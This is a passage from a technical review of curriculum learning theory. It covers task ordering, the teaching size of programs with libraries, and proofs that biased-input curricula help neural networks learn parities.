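where the double bars stand for the sum of squared entries and I is the identity matrix. C<sub>in</sub> lists how similar the inputs of each pair of tasks are, with the tasks in training order, C<sub>out</sub> does the same for the outputs, and U is the part of C<sub>in</sub> above its diagonal. Changing the order changes which similarities fall in U, and so changes the error.

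Take three tasks, A, B and C, that produce the same outputs from their hidden factors and differ only in their inputs. Let the similarity be 0.5 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 0.25 between A and C. An untrained network has a total error of 3. After training, the formula gives:

| Order | Total error |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.203 |
| B, A, C | 0.200 |
| A, C, B | 0.066 |

The other three orders are mirror images of these and give the same errors. The best order leaves the most typical task, B, until last and puts the two least similar tasks next to each other.

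Li and Hiratani derive two general rules for ordering tasks that are positively related on average. The network should learn the least typical tasks first and the most typical last, and consecutive tasks should differ as much as possible. For five tasks in a chain, the worst order gave about seven times the error of the best. The rules are approximate, and in simulations, learning the most typical task last did not reliably help when the average similarity was low.

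The second rule agrees with the experiments of Tsipory and colleagues, who also trained a single model on every task. It does not agree with the rule of Pentina and colleagues, whose learner kept a separate classifier for each task.

The best order may look bad for most of training. For tasks related like the branches of a tree, one of the best orders was worse than average until about the fourth task, so a trainer who picks each task by its immediate effect could miss that order.

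To apply the rules to images, Li and Hiratani estimated the similarity of two tasks by training a network on each and testing it on the other. This takes one training run per task, whereas trying every order of seven tasks would take 5,040 runs. On Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, both rules gave higher average accuracy than random order or the opposite rules.

### Why wider networks gain less

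All of Saglietti and colleagues' results concern a one-layer student. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues, 2024) studies a two-layer network on a task where training can get stuck. The examples form four clusters around the points μ₁, −μ₁, μ₂ and −μ₂, in a space with many more dimensions than the two that determine the label. The first two clusters have one label and the other two have the opposite one. No straight boundary separates the labels, so the network needs a hidden layer with at least four units, one for each cluster.

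Training fails when several units settle on the same cluster and leave another uncovered. If each unit is equally likely to start nearest to any cluster, four units have only a 9% chance of covering all four clusters, while ten units have a 78% chance. A wider network is therefore more likely to start well. The paper's title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that large networks succeed because some part of them is likely to start in a good position.

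A curriculum can also correct a bad start. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues made the early examples easier by moving the cluster centres up to three times further out, then gradually moved them back over the first tenth of training. With four hidden units and moderate noise, the network covered more clusters and reached a lower loss with the curriculum than with the same examples in random order. With high noise, no order did much better than chance. With very little noise, the curriculum slightly reduced the number of clusters covered, because random fluctuations help units escape a bad start and easy examples suppress those fluctuations.

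The curriculum also made better use of rare easy examples. When Sarao Mannelli and colleagues kept the number of easy examples at 1,000 and lengthened the training, those examples still helped when they came first but no longer helped when training was in random order.

The curriculum's final advantage shrank as the network gained hidden units, because wide networks covered all four clusters without a curriculum. The pattern was similar on real images. On CIFAR-10 images with distracting frames, the advantage declined as the network gained more filters. On Fashion-MNIST with added noise, it grew until the layers had about 100 units and then declined. The curriculum runs also lowered the learning rate at the switch to hard examples, which may explain part of the advantage.

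Sarao Mannelli and colleagues conjecture that this happens in deep learning generally. Adding parameters often makes a loss behave more like a convex one, and on a convex loss a curriculum has little effect on the final result. This would explain why Wu and colleagues found no gains in their experiments with clean images and long training. But curricula sometimes help very large models in language and reinforcement learning, and Sarao Mannelli and colleagues suggest that those models may still be small relative to their tasks. That explanation is hard to test without an independent way to measure how large a network a task needs.

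### A theory of shaping

In the models above, easy and hard examples train the same weights. Animal trainers, by contrast, often teach the parts of a task separately before combining them. Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024), in *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?*, built a teacher-student model of this procedure. It has K basic skills, each with its own teacher and student network. In the full task, the right choice at each moment depends on a weighted sum of the outputs for all the skills. The student has to learn both the skills and the weights in this sum, which Lee and colleagues call the context.

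The student makes L choices in a row and updates its weights only if all of them are right. A beginner that guesses between two options succeeds once in 2<sup>L</sup> attempts, so learning is slow at first. Up to constant factors, learning the skills separately and then combining them takes a time of

K · 2<sup>L−2</sup> + p<sup>2−L</sup>,

where p is the probability of a right choice when the student first meets the full task. For two skills, learning the full task directly takes

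2<sup>L−2</sup> / (a₁² + a₂²),

where a₁ is the student's initial context weight for skill 1 multiplied by the correct one, and a₂ is the same product for skill 2.

If the initial context is correct, with equal weights on both skills, then a₁ and a₂ are both 0.5. For L = 8, the first formula gives about 129 and the second gives 128, so separate lessons save nothing. If the student instead starts with all its weight on a skill that should have a weight of only 0.25, the formulas give about 1,024 for direct learning and about 154 for separate lessons. Separate lessons help here because the student practises a skill that its initial context would have led it to neglect.

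In this second case, the advantage of separate lessons approaches a factor of eight as L grows. Solomonoff's lessons save far more time because each is a much shorter search than the full task. Lee and colleagues' lessons have as many choices per attempt as the full task, so learning time grows exponentially with L under both methods. Direct learning also has an advantage that separate lessons lack, because a student that has learned one skill makes the right choice more often and so learns the others faster.

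Practising the skills first also protects against noise. When Lee and colleagues added random noise mainly to the context updates, a student trained this way learned the full task, while one trained directly on the full task failed.

The model leaves out much of the problem of reusing old knowledge. Each skill has its own network from the start, so the student never has to learn where one skill ends and another begins, and learning one skill cannot overwrite another. The skills are also unrelated, so the order of the lessons makes no difference. The full task is only a weighted sum of the skills, which cannot express how a program calls one routine inside another or repeats a routine.

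### Assumptions behind the exact curves

The calculations use random inputs, usually Gaussian, and networks with one or two layers. Mignacco and Mori argue that the Gaussian assumption matters less than it may seem, because a sum of many independent inputs follows a bell curve whatever their individual distributions. But pixels in a photograph and words in a sentence are not independent, and how such structure changes the best schedule is an open question. The calculations also keep the number of hidden units fixed while the number of inputs grows without limit, and nobody has yet identified a small set of order parameters for large modern networks.

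A further problem is that the researchers define difficulty using knowledge of the solution. Sorting examples by the noise in their irrelevant inputs requires knowing which inputs the teacher ignores, and moving the cluster centres apart requires knowing where they are. The same is true of the image experiments, where the researchers added the noise, frames or distracting photographs themselves. In an ordinary dataset, some examples are hard because they are cluttered and others because they are rare, ambiguous or mislabeled, and the exact curves do not show how to tell them apart.

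## The shortest course of examples for teaching programs

Unlike a linear model, a program can call another program, so a learner can use a program it has stored to write the next one. In *Conditional Teaching Size*, Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo (2021) asked what order of teaching a set of programs minimizes the total size of the examples in bits. Their paper appeared at a conference as *Optimal Teaching Curricula with Compositional Simplicity Priors*.

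The 2021 paper described theoretical work on curriculum learning as "not abundant and limited to continuous models", meaning models whose parameters change smoothly. This is true of the three papers it cites there, which include Weinshall and colleagues' theorem on linear regression and Pentina and colleagues' bound for sequences of linear classifiers. But Solomonoff, Schmidhuber, Rivest and Sloan, and Angluin and colleagues had earlier studied how to learn programs or formulas in stages, under other names. The paper itself cites Solomonoff as a pioneer of incremental learning.

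There was a gap, but it was narrower than the claim suggests. In the older theories, a trainer or teacher chooses the order, and none of these theories calculates which order lets a teacher use the smallest examples.

### Counting bits instead of examples

This section builds on *The teaching size* (Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2019), a paper in machine teaching, which studies how a teacher who knows the learner's method should choose examples. In the paper, a concept is a function from bit strings to bit strings, and an example is an input with its output. The learner tries programs from shortest to longest, breaking ties alphabetically, and returns the first one that gives the right output on every example within a time limit. The teacher tries sets of examples from smallest to largest, measured in bits, and sends the first one that makes the learner return a program for the concept.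 The size of that set is the concept's teaching size.

The examples 0100 → 1000 and 10010 → 00101 are enough to teach a learner a program that moves the first bit of a string to the end. One example is never enough, because it also fits one of two shorter programs. Both drop the first bit, but one always adds a 0 to the end and the other always adds a 1.

Infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples, but the teacher has to rule out only those that the learner tries before the right one. There are finitely many of these, and each one that computes a different function fails on some input, so one example with that input rules it out. The time limit makes the procedure computable, since no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. Telle and colleagues prove that with a limit of t(n) steps for inputs of length n, the teacher can teach every function that some program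 computes within that limit on all inputs.

The older teaching dimension counts examples, however long they are. A program that prints the same million-bit string for every input may need only one example, but that example has a million bits. *Finite Biased Teaching with Infinite Concept Classes* (2018) considers a teacher who picks concepts at random and favours those with short programs. With a suitable way of encoding program lengths, the average number of examples is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.4, but this bound doesn't limit the size of the examples.

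Counting examples also prevents the teacher from searching sets of examples from smallest to largest. There are infinitely many sets with one example, so a teacher who starts with those never reaches the sets with two. If size is measured in bits, the search can reach every set, because there are only finitely many sets of each size.

Telle and colleagues tested the method in P3, a universal language (one that can express any computable function) with only seven instructions. They went through 17,252 sets of examples with up to seven symbols each and found sets that teach 5,062 programs. The smallest set had one example for 663 of these programs, two for 2,563, three for 1,689 and four for 147. Using more examples can reduce the total number of symbols. One program can be taught with the single example 0000 → 10001, which has nine symbols, or with two examples that have four symbols in total.

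They then measured programs and examples in bits, using an efficient code for the examples. In most cases the examples were smaller than the program they taught. Sending examples can therefore take fewer bits than sending the program, if the receiver can do the search.

### Why small examples cannot teach very complex programs

There is a limit to how much smaller the examples can be. Let K(c) be the length of the shortest program for a concept c, and TS(c) its teaching size. Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo prove that

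K(c) ≤ TS(c) + k,

where k is a constant. The proof builds a program for c out of the examples:

1. Take the smallest set of examples that teaches c, and write it into a new program as data.
2. Add code for the learner.
3. When the new program receives an input, it runs the learner on the stored examples, which gives a program for c, and then runs that program on the input.

The new program computes c. Its length is TS(c) plus the length of the learner's code and a few instructions to join the parts, so the shortest program for c cannot be longer than that.

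This means that concepts cannot keep getting more complex while all having small sets of examples. The same limit follows more directly from counting. There are fewer than 2<sup>21</sup> strings of 20 bits or fewer, so at most about two million concepts can have a teaching size of 20 bits or less.

The theorem gives very little information about small programs. The programs in the P3 experiment were at most a few dozen bits long, and the learner's code would almost certainly be longer. The constant k also depends on the time limit, because the learner's code has to include that limit. If each concept needs its own limit, k is no longer the same for all concepts.

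A short program can need a very large set of examples, so the bound does not hold in the other direction. For example, a program might test whether a number is even but give the wrong answer for 2<sup>300</sup>. A few instructions can describe this exception, but the teacher can reveal it only with an example that contains the 301-bit number. Telle and colleagues found a few small programs whose examples were larger than the programs.

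### Teaching with a library

To study sequences of lessons, Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo give the learner a library that stores the program it finds in each lesson. Later programs can call a stored program with a single instruction, written @. Their conditional teaching size, TS(b | a), is the number of bits in the smallest set of examples that teaches b to a learner with a in its library. If the library holds several programs, each call also needs a few bits to identify the program.

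In *Heuristic search of optimal machine teaching curricula*, Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo (2023) worked out every case for a small set of line drawings on a grid. An example is a sequence of strokes north, south, east or west (N, S, E, W), followed by a plus if the drawing belongs to the concept and a minus if it does not. A program consists of the moves U, D, R and L (up, down, right and left), calls to the library, and a closing bracket, which lets the program return to its start or carry on. A program accepts any drawing it can produce, including one that stops partway. Each symbol in an example and each instruction in a program takes 3 bits.

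The three concepts are:

- a = RURD), which goes right, up, right and down, and can repeat.
- b = RRURD), which is the same with one more step to the right at the start of each round.
- c = R)URD), which allows any number of steps to the right, but at least one, before going up.

To teach *a* from nothing, the teacher sends ENESEN+, which has seven symbols and therefore 21 bits. The fifth stroke begins a second round, but the program RURDR, which draws only those five strokes, fits just as well and comes earlier in the learner's order, so the sixth stroke is needed to rule it out.

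The costs of each concept, in bits, depend on what the learner already has in its library:

| Concept | Empty library | After a | After b | After c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 21 | – | 21 | 30 |
| b | 24 | 12 | – | 36 |
| c | 24 | 24 | 24 | – |

Once the learner knows a, it can write b as R@, which has two instructions instead of six. The 12-bit example EEN+ is now enough to teach b. Without the library, the learner would have answered that example with the three-stroke program RRU.

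### When an earlier lesson makes the next one harder

Learning c first has the opposite effect. Every drawing that belongs to a also belongs to c, because c allows one step to the right as well as several. With c in the library, the program @ has a single instruction and accepts all of a's drawings, so the learner returns c however many of them it is given. The teacher has to add a drawing that belongs to c but not to a. The smallest is EE−, which takes 9 bits and raises the total from 21 to 30.

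Teaching b after c is even worse. The drawing EN− would rule out c, but the program R@, which puts an extra step in front of c, would still fit and is shorter than b. The teacher needs EEE− to rule out both, which takes 12 bits and raises the total from 24 to 36.

A library shortens wrong programs as well as right ones, so a wrong program that used to be longer than the right one may now be shorter and still fit the old examples. Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo call this interposition. In their example, 3<sup>1</sup> = 3 and 2<sup>2</sup> = 4 fit both exponentiation and multiplication. If the learner already has multiplication in its library, it will return that, and the teacher has to add an example such as 2<sup>3</sup> = 8.

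Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo prove that almost any concept can have this problem, as long as its program has more than one instruction. Their proof considers every set of correct examples that is no larger than the smallest set that teaches the concept. It builds a lookup table that gives the right output for every example in these sets and a wrong output for one other input. If this table is in the library, a single call to it fits all of these sets, so the teacher needs a larger one. The table is built only to mislead the learner, so the proof does not show how common the problem is, but the drawings show that it also happens with ordinary concepts.

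Interposition does not affect the length of the shortest program, since the learner can always ignore the library. Description length and teaching size can therefore favour opposite orders. Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo construct a complex concept b and a second concept a that copies b on very long inputs and never stops on shorter ones. Given b, a has a short description, because it is b with a test added. But a set of examples must include a very long input to distinguish a from a program that never stops. So a is easier to describe given b than b is given a, but teaching a after b is harder than teaching b after a.

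They also give a condition under which an earlier lesson cannot interpose. Suppose the learner has stored a program of A instructions, and the next concept needs B instructions without the library and only B′ with it. A wrong program can interpose only if it has at most B′ instructions when it uses the library, but comes after the right program when every call is written out in full. If it came before the right program when written out, the learner would already have returned it in a lesson without the library. Written out, such a program has at most 1 + (B′ − 1)A instructions, so it cannot interpose if B is larger than this. With A = 4, B = 8 and B′ = 2, the limit is 5 and the lesson is safe. The result assumes that the stored program does not itself fit the next concept's examples, and this assumption fails when a follows c.

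### Comparing every curriculum

Because old lessons can do harm, Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo define a curriculum as one or more separate branches. The order of concepts within a branch matters, but each branch starts with an empty library, so the order of the branches does not. The number of possible curricula for n concepts is

n! · Σ<sub>k=0</sub><sup>n−1</sup> C(n − 1, k) / (k + 1)!,

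where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n − 1. To see why, put the concepts in a row, which can be done in n! ways, and cut the row at k of the n − 1 gaps. This gives k + 1 branches, and dividing by (k + 1)! removes the duplicates that differ only in the order of the branches. Three concepts have 13 curricula, four have 73, and ten have almost 59 million.

For the three drawings, these are some of the 13, where an arrow joins concepts in one branch and a comma separates branches:

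| Curriculum | Cost of each concept, in bits | Total |
|---|---|---|
| a → b, c | 21 + 12 + 24 | 57 |
| a → b → c | 21 + 12 + 24 | 57 |
| a → c → b | 21 + 24 + 21 | 66 |
| a, b, c | 21 + 24 + 24 | 69 |
| c → a → b | 24 + 30 + 24 | 78 |
| c → b → a | 24 + 36 + 30 | 90 |

The worst curriculum is 58% longer than the best, at 90 to 57. The 2023 paper gives 63.3%, but that is the best length as a share of the worst. The worst curriculum is also 30% longer than teaching each concept separately, so a badly ordered curriculum can be worse than none.

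The table also shows that teaching b takes 21 bits after a and c, but 24 after c and a, although the library holds the same two programs. Calls to the program stored first come earlier in the learner's order. If a is stored first, the learner tries R@ with a, the right answer, before R@ with c, so the teacher does not have to rule out R@ with c.

In this example, keeping c in the same branch does no harm as long as it comes last, but that is not always true. In a second set of drawings, Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo replace a and b with versions that do not repeat. Each of these increases the number of bits needed to teach c, from 24 to 33 if the learner knows both. The single best curriculum teaches c in its own branch and takes 51 bits, compared with 60 for the same order in one branch. A learner can therefore save examples by setting aside what it knows, if the teacher can tell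 it when.

A third set adds a fourth concept, d = RD), which is the last part of each of the original three. Teaching the four separately takes 84 bits, and the best order, d → a → b → c, takes 63. But d alone takes 15 bits and shortens the teaching of the other three by only 9, from 57 to 48, so a course that teaches only a, b and c is shorter without it. Adding a lesson on a shared part shortens a course only if enough later concepts use that part.

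### Searching for the best order

The 2021 paper gives an algorithm called I-search, which finds the best curriculum without working out every cost in full:

1. Compare the concepts in pairs. If teaching x first does not raise the cost of y, and teaching y first does not lower the cost of x, discard every curriculum with a branch that starts y → x.
2. Take the total cost of teaching every concept separately as the best so far.
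3. Go through the remaining curricula and add up their costs concept by concept. Abandon a curriculum as soon as its total reaches the best so far.
4. For each concept, try larger and larger sets of examples until no wrong program interposes. Limits on the length of such programs and on their number of library calls narrow this search.

In the drawing example, the first step alone removes six of the 13 curricula. This step assumes that the order in which the learner stored two programs does not affect later lessons, and the 2021 paper ensures this by sorting the library. The algorithm also needs to tell whether two programs compute the same function. No general method exists for this, so the algorithm treats two programs as equal if they agree on all sets of examples up to a chosen size. Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo prove that I-search returns a best curriculum if each concept's program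 also runs within the time limit on all the examples that the search might use.

I-search is too slow in general, so the 2023 paper uses A*, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a graph. A* builds curricula one concept at a time. For each partial curriculum, it adds the bits used so far to an estimate of the bits still needed, and it always extends the one with the lowest sum. It is guaranteed to find the curriculum that uses the fewest bits if the estimate is never too high.

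The estimate multiplies a concept's original teaching size by the ratio of the lengths of its shortest programs with and without the library. The program for b shrinks from six instructions to two when the learner knows a, so the estimate for b is 24 × 2/6 = 8 bits, but the true teaching size is 12 bits. The estimate is too low because examples always have some extra bits that do not shrink with the program, and here the example set is 6 bits longer than the program both before and after the lesson on a. Interposition only increases the true teaching size, so it cannot make the estimate too high. The proof covers drawings that the teacher can teach without negative examples when the library is empty.

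Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo compared A* with Dijkstra's algorithm, which also guarantees the best result but uses no estimate, and with a greedy method that always takes the cheapest next concept. They counted how many teaching sizes each method had to calculate:

| Concepts | All teaching sizes | Dijkstra | A* | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 15 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| a and b without repetition, c | 15 | 14 | 7 | 6 |
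| a, b, c, d | 64 | 54 | 15 | 10 |

For the four concepts, the paper's text gives 13 calculations for A*, but its results table gives 15. The greedy method found a best curriculum in all three cases with the least work, but it is not guaranteed to find one. Three sets of very similar drawings are too few to show how often it would fail.

### What the framework leaves out

The savings matter because each calculation is slow. Finding the cost of c after a took about nine days on three reserved processor cores, and finding its cost after a, b and d took more than two months, even though the program for c has only six instructions. The learner's search grows exponentially with the length of the program, and the teacher has to repeat that search for each set of examples it tries.

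Teaching size does not include the time the learner spends searching for a program. Without a library, the learner may have to try all 19,530 programs of six instructions or fewer to find b, which has six. With a in the library, b has two instructions, and there are only 42 programs of that length or shorter. The lesson on a halves the examples for b but cuts the longest possible search by a factor of more than 400. Solomonoff's conceptual jump size measures only the reduction in search.

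The two measures can also disagree about which curriculum is best. The curricula a → b, c and a → b → c both take 57 bits. In the first, c has its own branch, so the learner searches the 19,530 programs. In the second, the library also contains a and b, which are no use for c but slow the search by raising the number of programs of the same length or shorter to about 34,800.

Many programs in a universal language compute the same function, which makes the search longer. *When Redundancy Matters* (2024) examines this problem and studies how to teach particular programs instead of functions. One of its experiments in P3 covers the first 10,000 programs. *Teaching a Minimalist Machine to Discover Recursive Programs for Arithmetic* (2026) describes a learner that acquires arithmetic relations one at a time and can use each of them in later programs. It argues that earlier relations reduce the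 search for later ones, as Solomonoff expected. The same relations also make wrong programs shorter, which creates a risk of interposition.

The framework doesn't allow for noise either, and one wrong label can rule out the right program, as in Schmidhuber's system. If the teacher's example for a is mislabeled as ENESEN− instead of ENESEN+, the learner returns a program that draws a single stroke.

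The teacher also has to know exactly how the learner chooses among programs. One four-instruction program in P3 prints 011 if its input starts with 0, and 1 if it starts with 1. Its smallest set of examples is 0 → 011, which contains no information about inputs that start with 1. The learner gets those right only because the shortest program that fits the example happens to treat them the same way as the program being taught.

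*Think Big, Teach Small* (Jaimovitch-López, Castellano-Falcón and colleagues, 2021) gave such minimal sets to learners with other biases. It used eight P3 programs of one to eight instructions and tested 30 people, several versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and systems that search for programs in other languages. Each learner saw the minimal examples first, then two more, then another three. GPT-3 did about as well as the people or better, and its performance fell as the programs became more complex. This suggests that a language model can have some preference for simple rules without searching for the shortest program, but the experiment did not test sequences of concepts.

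The theory also does not apply directly to neural networks. Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo say that adapting it is not straightforward, because it relies on discrete programs that the learner can list in order. They suggest giving instructions different weights, so that a probability distribution determines the order of the programs. But a network has no frozen library, so a call to a stored program would still have no definite length in bits.

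The worked curricula also use a language that is not universal. A program in the drawing language can begin with only one kind of stroke, so no program accepts exactly the two drawings N and E. Telle and colleagues used a universal language but taught one concept at a time. The theorems about libraries and interposition hold for universal languages, but the best orders have been calculated only for the drawings.

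## Proofs that a curriculum saves training steps: the parity problem

The clearest proofs that a curriculum helps neural networks concern parities, which are much simpler rules than programs. A parity multiplies together k of the d input bits, each of which is +1 or −1, so the label is +1 if an even number of those k bits are negative and −1 otherwise. The learner has to find out from labelled examples which k bits determine the label. If k is 20 and d is 100, there are about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible sets.

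The model of Saglietti and colleagues also had some irrelevant inputs, but each relevant input correlated with the label by itself. In a parity on uniformly random inputs, no single input correlates with the label.

### Why gradient descent gets no signal

Suppose a learner has guessed 19 of the 20 hidden bits correctly and one wrongly. The label it predicts differs from the true label by a factor of two unrelated random bits, so the two labels agree exactly half the time. A guess with all 20 bits wrong also agrees half the time. Every wrong guess is right equally often, so the learner cannot tell when it is getting closer. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, explain that it may therefore have to search through all possible sets of bits.

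Statistical query (SQ) learners, which see only noisy averages over the data, provably need at least on the order of d<sup>k</sup> computations to learn the parity. For gradient descent with limited precision, the lower bound is d<sup>Ω(k)</sup>, meaning that the exponent grows at least in proportion to k. This bound holds for any network design and initial weights.

The data contain enough information to find the parity. If we write +1 as 0 and −1 as 1, a parity is a sum in which 1 + 1 = 0, and each example gives one linear equation about which bits belong to the set. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, finds the set from little more than d examples. This method needs exact labels, though, and researchers conjecture that parities with even a little label noise are hard for every algorithm. One very unusual network also learns any parity by SGD with small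 batches, because its design imitates a different algorithm. The difficulty therefore comes from training ordinary networks with averaged gradients.

### What biased inputs reveal

Now suppose that each bit is independent and has mean μ instead of 0. If bit j belongs to the hidden set, multiplying the label by x<sub>j</sub> cancels that bit and leaves a product of k − 1 bits, whose average is μ<sup>k−1</sup>. The average label is μ<sup>k</sup> and the average of x<sub>j</sub> is μ, so the covariance is

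μ<sup>k−1</sup> − μ<sup>k+1</sup>.

If bit j is not in the set, the product has k + 1 different bits and averages μ<sup>k+1</sup>, so the covariance is zero. A learner can therefore test the bits one at a time.

For k = 20 and μ = 0.95, the covariance of a hidden bit is about 0.037, almost the largest possible for this k. After 1,000 examples, the typical chance error for an irrelevant bit is about 0.009, a quarter of the covariance. The covariance falls to about 0.0000014 at μ = 0.5, where the same certainty would take about six trillion examples, and to zero at μ = 0.

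This works because only one bit in 40 is negative when μ is 0.95, and if an example has a single negative bit, its label is −1 exactly when that bit is in the hidden set.

### Two stages instead of one

Training on biased examples alone is not enough, because the goal is to predict well on uniform inputs. A uniform input of 100 bits has about 50 bits equal to −1, and a biased example almost never does. In Cornacchia and Mossel's experiments, networks trained only on strongly biased inputs fitted them perfectly but made many errors on uniform inputs.

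Their curriculum therefore has two stages, biased inputs and then uniform ones. In the proofs, one large step on biased data trains the first layer of a two-layer network to pick out the hidden bits. The second layer then trains on uniform data to combine them. The total computation is d<sup>O(1)</sup>, where the exponent does not grow with k, compared with d<sup>Ω(k)</sup> for gradient descent of limited precision on uniform inputs alone.

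Cornacchia and Mossel prove this for two losses. With the hinge loss, the bound on the number of computations is about d<sup>19</sup>. At d = 100 this is 10<sup>38</sup>, far more than it would take to try every possible set, so the theorem is useful only for showing how the number of computations grows. With a covariance loss, which compares how far the label and the network's output each lie from their averages, the bound falls to about d³k⁸. The initial bias must also increase with k, with the mean approaching 1, because with a fixed bias the number of computations is exponential in k.

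In the main experiment, a two-layer network with 100 hidden units had to learn a parity of 20 bits among 100. When training started with μ = 0.95, it succeeded in 16,000 epochs. Its error on uniform inputs stayed at one half throughout the first stage and then dropped quickly to zero in the second, so a trainer watching only that error might have stopped too early. A network trained on uniform inputs from the start had learned nothing after 25,000 epochs. Both networks used the square loss, which the theorems do not cover.

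### Where a fixed number of stages fails

The same paper constructs functions, called Hamming mixtures, on which this kind of curriculum fails. A Hamming mixture has two hidden sets, S and T. The label is the parity of S if the number of positive bits is at or below a threshold, and the parity of T otherwise.

Suppose there are 1,000 bits, the threshold is 375, and each bit is positive with probability 1/4 in the first stage. Nearly every first-stage example then has between 200 and 300 positive bits, so the labels give only the parity of S. Uniform examples have about 500 positive bits, so the second-stage labels give only the parity of T. Learning S gives no information about T, so the learner has to learn a parity on uniform inputs from scratch.

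Cornacchia and Mossel prove that for every curriculum with a fixed number of stages, noisy gradient descent fails at some threshold. The proof assumes that T grows with d and that the network size, number of steps and precision are all polynomial in d. Their explanation assumes that every early stage lies on the opposite side of the threshold from the uniform inputs. It therefore doesn't cover a curriculum with one early stage of mostly positive bits and another of mostly negative bits, where at least one stage would include examples labelled by the parity that matters, wherever the threshold was.

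They conjecture that a continuous schedule, which shifts the bias a little at every step, can learn any Hamming mixture efficiently. The conjecture still appears to be open. The covariance formula suggests one obstacle. If the schedule moves from 1/4 to 1/2 in the example above, the parity of T starts to dominate only when the probability passes 3/8. Each bit then has a mean of −1/4, and for a parity of 20 bits the covariance is only about 3 × 10<sup>−12</sup>. A schedule that starts with mostly positive bits would reveal T immediately, but the trainer would have to know whether the threshold is above or below one half.

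### Two orders on the same data

In the two-stage theorems, the curriculum learner can request labelled examples from any distribution, while the ordinary learner gets only uniform ones. In their theorem on mixed inputs, Abbe and colleagues remove this difference by giving both learners the same dataset, in which a small fraction ρ of examples are sparse (mostly positive bits, with mean μ) and the rest are uniform. The curriculum learner selects the sparse examples for its first phase by counting negative bits, which does not require knowing the hidden set.

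For a fixed k, this learner reaches any chosen accuracy in about d steps. The proof uses a two-layer network, with the first layer trained in the first phase and the second layer in the second phase, and again uses a covariance loss. Unlike the earlier proofs, it holds for learning rates of ordinary size.

For the learner without a curriculum, the proof considers noisy SGD, which adds random noise to each gradient. Its accuracy after T steps is at most

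1/2 + (TPA/τ) · (1/C(d, k) + c<sub>k</sub>ρ²μ<sup>4k</sup> + 1/B)<sup>1/2</sup>,

where P is the number of parameters, A the largest gradient allowed, τ the noise level, B the batch size, C(d, k) the number of possible sets and c<sub>k</sub> a constant that depends on k. The middle term in the second bracket is small because sparse examples make up only a fraction ρ of each batch, so their signal almost disappears in the average.

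Suppose P is about d, A is about 1 and τ is about 1/d. Then TPA/τ is about Td². If ρ is d<sup>−3−δ</sup> for some δ > 0 and the other two terms are no larger than the middle one, the learner needs at least about d<sup>1+δ</sup> steps to do clearly better than guessing. Abbe and colleagues state this result for parities of at least 6 bits, but the first term is small enough only if k is at least 6 + 2δ. With δ = 1, the parity must have at least 8 bits, and training then takes about d steps with a curriculum and at least about d² without one.

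These conditions are extreme. With d = 100 and δ = 1, one example in 100 million is sparse, each batch needs about 10<sup>16</sup> examples, and the curriculum needs a dataset of about 10<sup>26</sup> examples. The lower bound also covers only noisy SGD, because nobody knows how to prove such bounds for SGD without added noise.

The experiments used more ordinary conditions, with batches of 64, the square loss and all layers training together. For a parity of 5 bits among 100, the number of steps needed with the curriculum did not depend on ρ, while ordinary training took longer as ρ fell. When half of the examples were sparse, the curriculum was slower than ordinary training. The curriculum can therefore make up for a shortage of easy examples, but it helps little when they are common.

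The benefit also depended on the target. The curriculum helped with x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ + ½x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆, where the second term adds one bit to the first. With x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ + ½x₆⋯x₁₁, it helped the network learn the first term but not the second. With ½(x₁x₂ + x₁⋯x₆), it hardly helped.

### Targets that guide the learner by themselves

Some functions are easy for SGD on uniform inputs although they contain a parity of high degree (a product of many bits). Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, study sums such as

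x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x<sub>k</sub>.

The first term correlates with a single bit, so the network can learn it immediately. It then needs only one new bit for each later term. With 30 inputs and k = 10, a five-layer network learned the whole sum, but with the same settings it learned nothing when the target was x₁x₂⋯x₁₀ alone. The paper also proves that a special network with sparse random connections learns such functions in polynomial time, if each term of two or more bits extends another term by one bit.

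*The merged-staircase property* (2022) sharpened the condition to one that is necessary and nearly sufficient for two-layer networks to learn a function of a few bits in about d steps. Each new term can combine bits from all earlier terms, not just one of them. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, then defined the leap of a function as the largest number of new bits any term introduces, with the terms ordered to make that number as small as possible. They conjecture that SGD needs about d<sup>L−1</sup> steps for a leap L of at least 2, and about d steps for a leap of 1, and they prove a version for some functions of Gaussian inputs.

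The parity x₁x₂x₃x₄ has a leap of 4, so with d = 100 it would take on the order of a million steps to learn. Adding the term x₁x₂ to the target lowers the leap to 2 and the number of steps to the order of 100. This has been described as SGD following an "adaptive curriculum", although the examples come in random order and the easier part to learn, x₁x₂, is a term in the label.

Biased inputs produce the same effect. Write each bit as its mean plus a deviation, x<sub>i</sub> = μ + z<sub>i</sub>. Then

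x₁x₂ = μ² + μ(z₁ + z₂) + z₁z₂,

so a parity of two bits turns into a staircase with single-bit terms. At μ = 0 those terms disappear. The first stage of the two-stage curriculum therefore supplies the lower steps that a pure parity lacks.

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a curriculum with many stages. The learner trains on examples with at most r₁ negative bits until its loss is low, then on those with at most r₂, and so on. On inputs with at most one negative bit, a parity of k bits equals x₁ + … + x<sub>k</sub> − (k − 1), since both are 1 if none of the k bits is negative and −1 if one is. The network can therefore start by learning a linear function of the hidden bits. With at most two negative bits it needs products of two bits, and later stages need products of more. The method relies on the tendency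 of many networks to learn the lowest-degree function that fits their data. The paper proves this tendency for a few simple models but gives no proof for the curriculum itself.

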